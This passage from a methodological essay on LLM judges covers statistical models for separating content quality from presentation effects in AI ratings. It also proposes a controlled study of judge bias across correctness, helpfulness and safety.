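θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of getting a high score on the attribute, and τ_c the threshold between neighbouring scores. If θ is 1, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0 and τ_c is 0.2, the right side is 0.3, and the higher of the two scores is e^0.3 = 1.35 times as likely as the lower. A rater harsher by 1 lowers this ratio to e^−0.7 = 0.50.

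Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to ratings from eight humans and from 17 small open-weight judges. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. With only the three experts and the seven larger judges, the rank correlation was 0.69. Most of the increase came from dropping the five crowdworkers, whose ratings barely agreed with the experts' in the earlier matrix.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each attribute fell from the model's predictions. These deviations were larger than the judges' median for 75% of the summaries on consistency but 35% on coherence. For the human raters, the figures were 51% and 57%. They interpret large deviations as a sign that a case is hard to judge. But the model gives each summary a single quality for all four attributes, so the ratings of an accurate but badly organised summary will deviate from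 the predictions even if every rater scores it correctly. The judges' deviations on consistency may arise partly because the judges separate consistency from the other attributes.

A Rasch model also assumes that every rater's scores rise equally sharply with quality. This is doubtful for judges, since the six that scored mathematics and science answers had loadings on correctness that ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. A graded-response model with a separate α for each judge would suit them better. If the same content appears in several versions, a researcher can measure the effect of presentation by replacing θ with a term for the content, a term for the version and their interaction.

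### What comparisons cannot identify

Pairwise verdicts avoid the ceiling, but they can't show whether two responses are both good or both dangerous, because adding the same amount to the strength of every response leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that in a more general model the unit of measurement is also arbitrary, so the analyst has to fix both it and the zero point.

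Comparisons can't separate quality from a judge's taste for presentation either, if every response has its own quality. Suppose the verdicts imply a strength of 1.5 for a verbose answer and 1.0 for a terse one, so the verbose answer wins σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. The judge may have no taste for verbosity and the verbose answer may be better, or verbosity may be worth 0.8 to the judge and the verbose answer may have a quality of only 0.7. Both explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison, including those with other answers.

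Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They changed the assumed taste for elaborate wording by up to one unit in either direction, re-estimated the qualities and measured how much worse the model fit. The fit did not change, even in the largest sets, which had 6,320 comparisons. When they instead gave the terse and elaborate versions of the same content a single shared quality, the log-likelihood changed by 172.7 in the largest sets. A change of about 2 is normally enough to reject a value. Both analyses used the same verdicts, so the extra information came from assuming that the two versions were equally good, and the estimate therefore depends on the quality of the rewrites.

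Arena's regression can estimate a length coefficient because it fits one strength per AI model instead of one per response, but the confounding within each model remains.

The order in which a judge sees two responses is easier to deal with because a researcher can swap it without changing either response. *DIAL* (2026), a method for calibrating judges against human preferences, estimates a separate order effect for each judge, which is possible as long as the order doesn't depend entirely on which responses are in the pair.

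Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use one ordered model for ratings, preferences and ties. They describe the judge's opinion as

judge's opinion = β × human opinion + γ × presentation features

With Arena votes as the human opinion, all six judges had negative coefficients for length, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. This means that the judges favoured long answers less than Arena's voters did, not that they disliked them. A preference that judges and voters share equally has a coefficient of zero. Maia Polo and colleagues did not alter any responses, so they caution that these are associations.

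### Ratings that come in clusters

Ratings of responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, as do ratings of responses by the same model. Treating them as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one part of RewardBench, each with votes from ten judges. The difference between preferred and rejected responses was significant in 79% of the draws when the test counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

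The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. A researcher can calculate the effect of presentation separately for each prompt and then measure how much it varies between them. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. Here the researcher must draw whole prompts with all their ratings, much as Sunkavalli drew whole essays.

Scores from one call also form a cluster, because the judge's overall impression can affect all of them. In the essay audit, using separate calls roughly halved this halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main analysis for the same reason. The problem may not affect every judge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated SummEval's four criteria about as sharply as the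 experts did, and far more sharply than the crowdworkers, whose four scores came close to being repeated ratings of a single item.

### Few judges, and related ones

Generalizability theory often treats judges as a random sample from a larger population, but a panel usually has only a few. Even if five judges were independent and their severity were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance between them would run from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

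LLM judges are also not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, five judges provided as much information as 1.96 independent ones, and nine provided only slightly more. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.40 for judges from one company.

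Two other results suggest that judges also share preferences in presentation. In Xu and colleagues' controlled test, 13 of 15 judges favoured elaborate wording even though it was unrelated to quality, but most of the frontier models did so only slightly. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges differed from people in similar ways.

It is therefore more honest to treat the judges as fixed, report the effect of presentation for each one, and limit the conclusions to those judges. The panel should still mix large and small models, because their errors overlap less, and the study should include human annotators.

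### Does a rewrite keep the content?

Every remedy that uses presentation versions depends on those versions differing only in presentation, but language models often change more than a researcher asks them to. To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. A reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after. From a simple comparison, a researcher would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

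To solve this, the researchers rewrite the text a second time, back to its original style, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Across the dataset, this estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

The method assumes that rewriting introduces similar unintended changes in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the other effects. Correcting typos meets the first condition. Changing the level of confidence often doesn't, because it strengthens the claim in one direction and weakens it in the other, so the changes don't cancel. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth and that someone has to judge it.

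Two blind checks would make that judgment more dependable. First, annotators mark each version against the criterion without seeing the other versions or the intended label, as in the safety experiment with bullet points and stories. Second, other annotators see two versions in random order and mark any claim that is missing from one or stronger in one than in the other. Some of these pairs should be decoys with a deliberate change of content, such as "some" to "all". If the annotators catch 80% of the decoys and correctly flag 4% of the real pairs, about 5% of the rewrites have probably changed the content.

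Even 5% can matter, because if each of those changes raises the rating by two points, they add 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points to the average effect of presentation.

### A study with 6,000 ratings per attribute

The study would start with 100 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer would first be written as a short list of claims. Two experts would check the claims independently and a third would settle disagreements, so that every answer has a gold label before it is styled. The errors should be harmless, so that a fair safety score is the same for both answers. They should also be hard enough to spot that judges sometimes miss them. In the controlled test by Xu and colleagues, seven of the fifteen judges identified the best answer every time, which leaves little room for presentation to affect the results. A pilot with other judges can identify suitable errors.

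A language model then turns each list of claims into three versions: a plain paragraph, a structured answer with headings and bold text, and a paragraph in a warm, assured tone. All three are rewrites, so none benefits from being an untouched original. They are about the same length, and none contains hedges, because hedges would change the claims. Length is better left to a separate study, because a longer answer may contain elaborate wording, which GPT-4o-mini always preferred in Xu and colleagues' tests, or obvious filler, which it penalised. Two models should each write the versions for half the prompts, to show whether the results depend on the writer. No judge should come from the same model family as either writer.

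Five judges score every response twice:

100 prompts × 2 content states × 3 versions × 5 judges × 2 repeats = 6,000 ratings per attribute

With correctness, helpfulness and safety as the attributes, the study needs 18,000 calls, each for one score from 1 to 5. The second repeat separates the three-way interaction of content, version and judge from random error. The judges should run at their usual sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness enters their replies. In the essay audit, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats disappeared at temperature zero. The researchers should also record each judge's exact version, since updates shift scores.

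A smaller run on 20 of the prompts could ask for all three scores in one call. This would take 1,200 calls and show how much a shared reply adds to halo. Another small run should tell the judges to reward style, as in the conference-paper experiment, to confirm that the study could detect such a preference.

The 60 ratings for each prompt are not independent. If each prompt's average difference between the assured and plain versions has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the 100 prompts, the mean difference has a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05 and a 95% interval of about ±0.10. The estimate of how much larger the effect is for wrong answers is less precise. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each content state and the effects in the two states vary independently, the interval is about ±0.14.

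Annotators would rate the 240 responses to 40 of the prompts. Three ratings of each response come to 720 ratings per attribute, which 18 annotators can provide if each rates one response to each of the 40 prompts. No annotator then sees two versions of the same answer, which could reveal the purpose of the study.

This subsample also corrects the judges' results. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when judges and people agree almost perfectly, probably because even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

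Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human ratings to correct an estimate based on many judge scores. Suppose the assured version gains 0.30 points from the judges across all 100 prompts. On the 40 shared prompts, it gains 0.28 from the judges and 0.20 from the annotators. The corrected estimate is

0.30 + (0.20 − 0.28) = 0.22

This estimates how annotators would respond to all 100 prompts, not how they should respond, so it doesn't replace the gold labels. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for the method, which the 40 prompts exceed, and warns that bootstrap intervals are often unreliable with fewer than about 100 items. Because the study is right at that threshold, the researchers should compare the bootstrap interval with an ordinary one based on the 100 prompt-level differences.

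### Why safety needs its own prompts

The factual prompts can show whether polish raises safety scores that should not change. Testing whether presentation hides real danger requires a second set of 100 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response.

Half of the responses in that set would be unsafe, but unsafe responses are rare in ordinary use. If 2% are unsafe, the variance in true safety is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, compared with 0.25 when half are. The share of rating variance that the study attributes to content would therefore greatly exaggerate the role of content in everyday safety ratings. The researchers should instead report, for each version, how often each judge misses unsafe responses and how often it flags safe ones. Small changes in these rates can be important. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary responses are unsafe, a version that raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7% adds about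 20 false alarms, as many as there are unsafe responses.

Refusals also confound content with presentation, because a refusal removes the harmful content and usually adds an apology and a formal tone. If every safe response were a refusal and every unsafe one a cheerful set of instructions, content and presentation would be perfectly correlated. The safe responses in the main study should therefore answer the prompt with harmless information of similar length, and both safe and unsafe responses should appear with and without an opening apology. A separate comparison should use actual refusals and vary only whether the wording is blunt or apologetic.

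The gold labels are also harder to establish. Whether a response is dangerous can depend on who might use it and what they already know, so trained reviewers need a written policy instead of an answer key. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy on general preferences but 71% on safety preferences, where their errors correlated at 0.60. Either the judges were worse at safety or the labels were less settled, and either way, agreement between the judges would be poor evidence that a label is correct.

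### What each model could show

With these data, the models answer different questions, and each interpretation can fail:

| Question | Analysis | What would count against the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Does presentation shift scores, especially for wrong answers? | Graded-response model with an interaction between content and version | The shift comes mainly from rewrites that the checkers doubted, or the interaction exists only in the raw scores |
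| How much of the variance comes from presentation? | Generalizability theory | The shares change greatly when one judge or version is left out |
| Do judges tell the attributes apart? | Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Correctness scores from different judges and versions agree no better than one judge's correctness and safety scores for the same version |
| How much of a score is trait and how much is the judge? | Trait-method factor model | The estimates are impossible or differ between halves of the prompts, or a judge's method factor follows the gold labels |
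| Does one impression raise all the scores? | Bifactor model | The model fits as well after shuffling the attributes, or the general factor mostly follows the gold labels |
| Can the judges' scores alone reveal a shared bias? | CARE, without the labels | Its quality score still changes with the version, or follows the gold labels no better than a simple average does |

The first analysis should be run first because it depends mainly on random error and the quality of the rewrites. The second is still useful if the first finds no average effect, since presentation may raise some scores and lower others. With only three versions, the second analysis will estimate how much their effects vary from answer to answer much better than how much versions in general differ in average score.

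If the bifactor model shows a strong general factor, the researchers should check whether polishing a response raises its score on that factor. If it does, presentation contributes to the factor. If not, the factor could still reflect a halo that starts from content, such as when a judge marks a harmless answer as unsafe because it is wrong. Comparing the safety scores of right and wrong answers would test for this kind of halo.

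The factor models are the least certain to work. The study has 600 responses but only 100 independent prompts, which is a small sample for a model with 30 or more parameters. The right and wrong answers also form two groups instead of a continuous range of quality, so the share of variance attributed to the trait depends heavily on how obvious the researchers made the errors.
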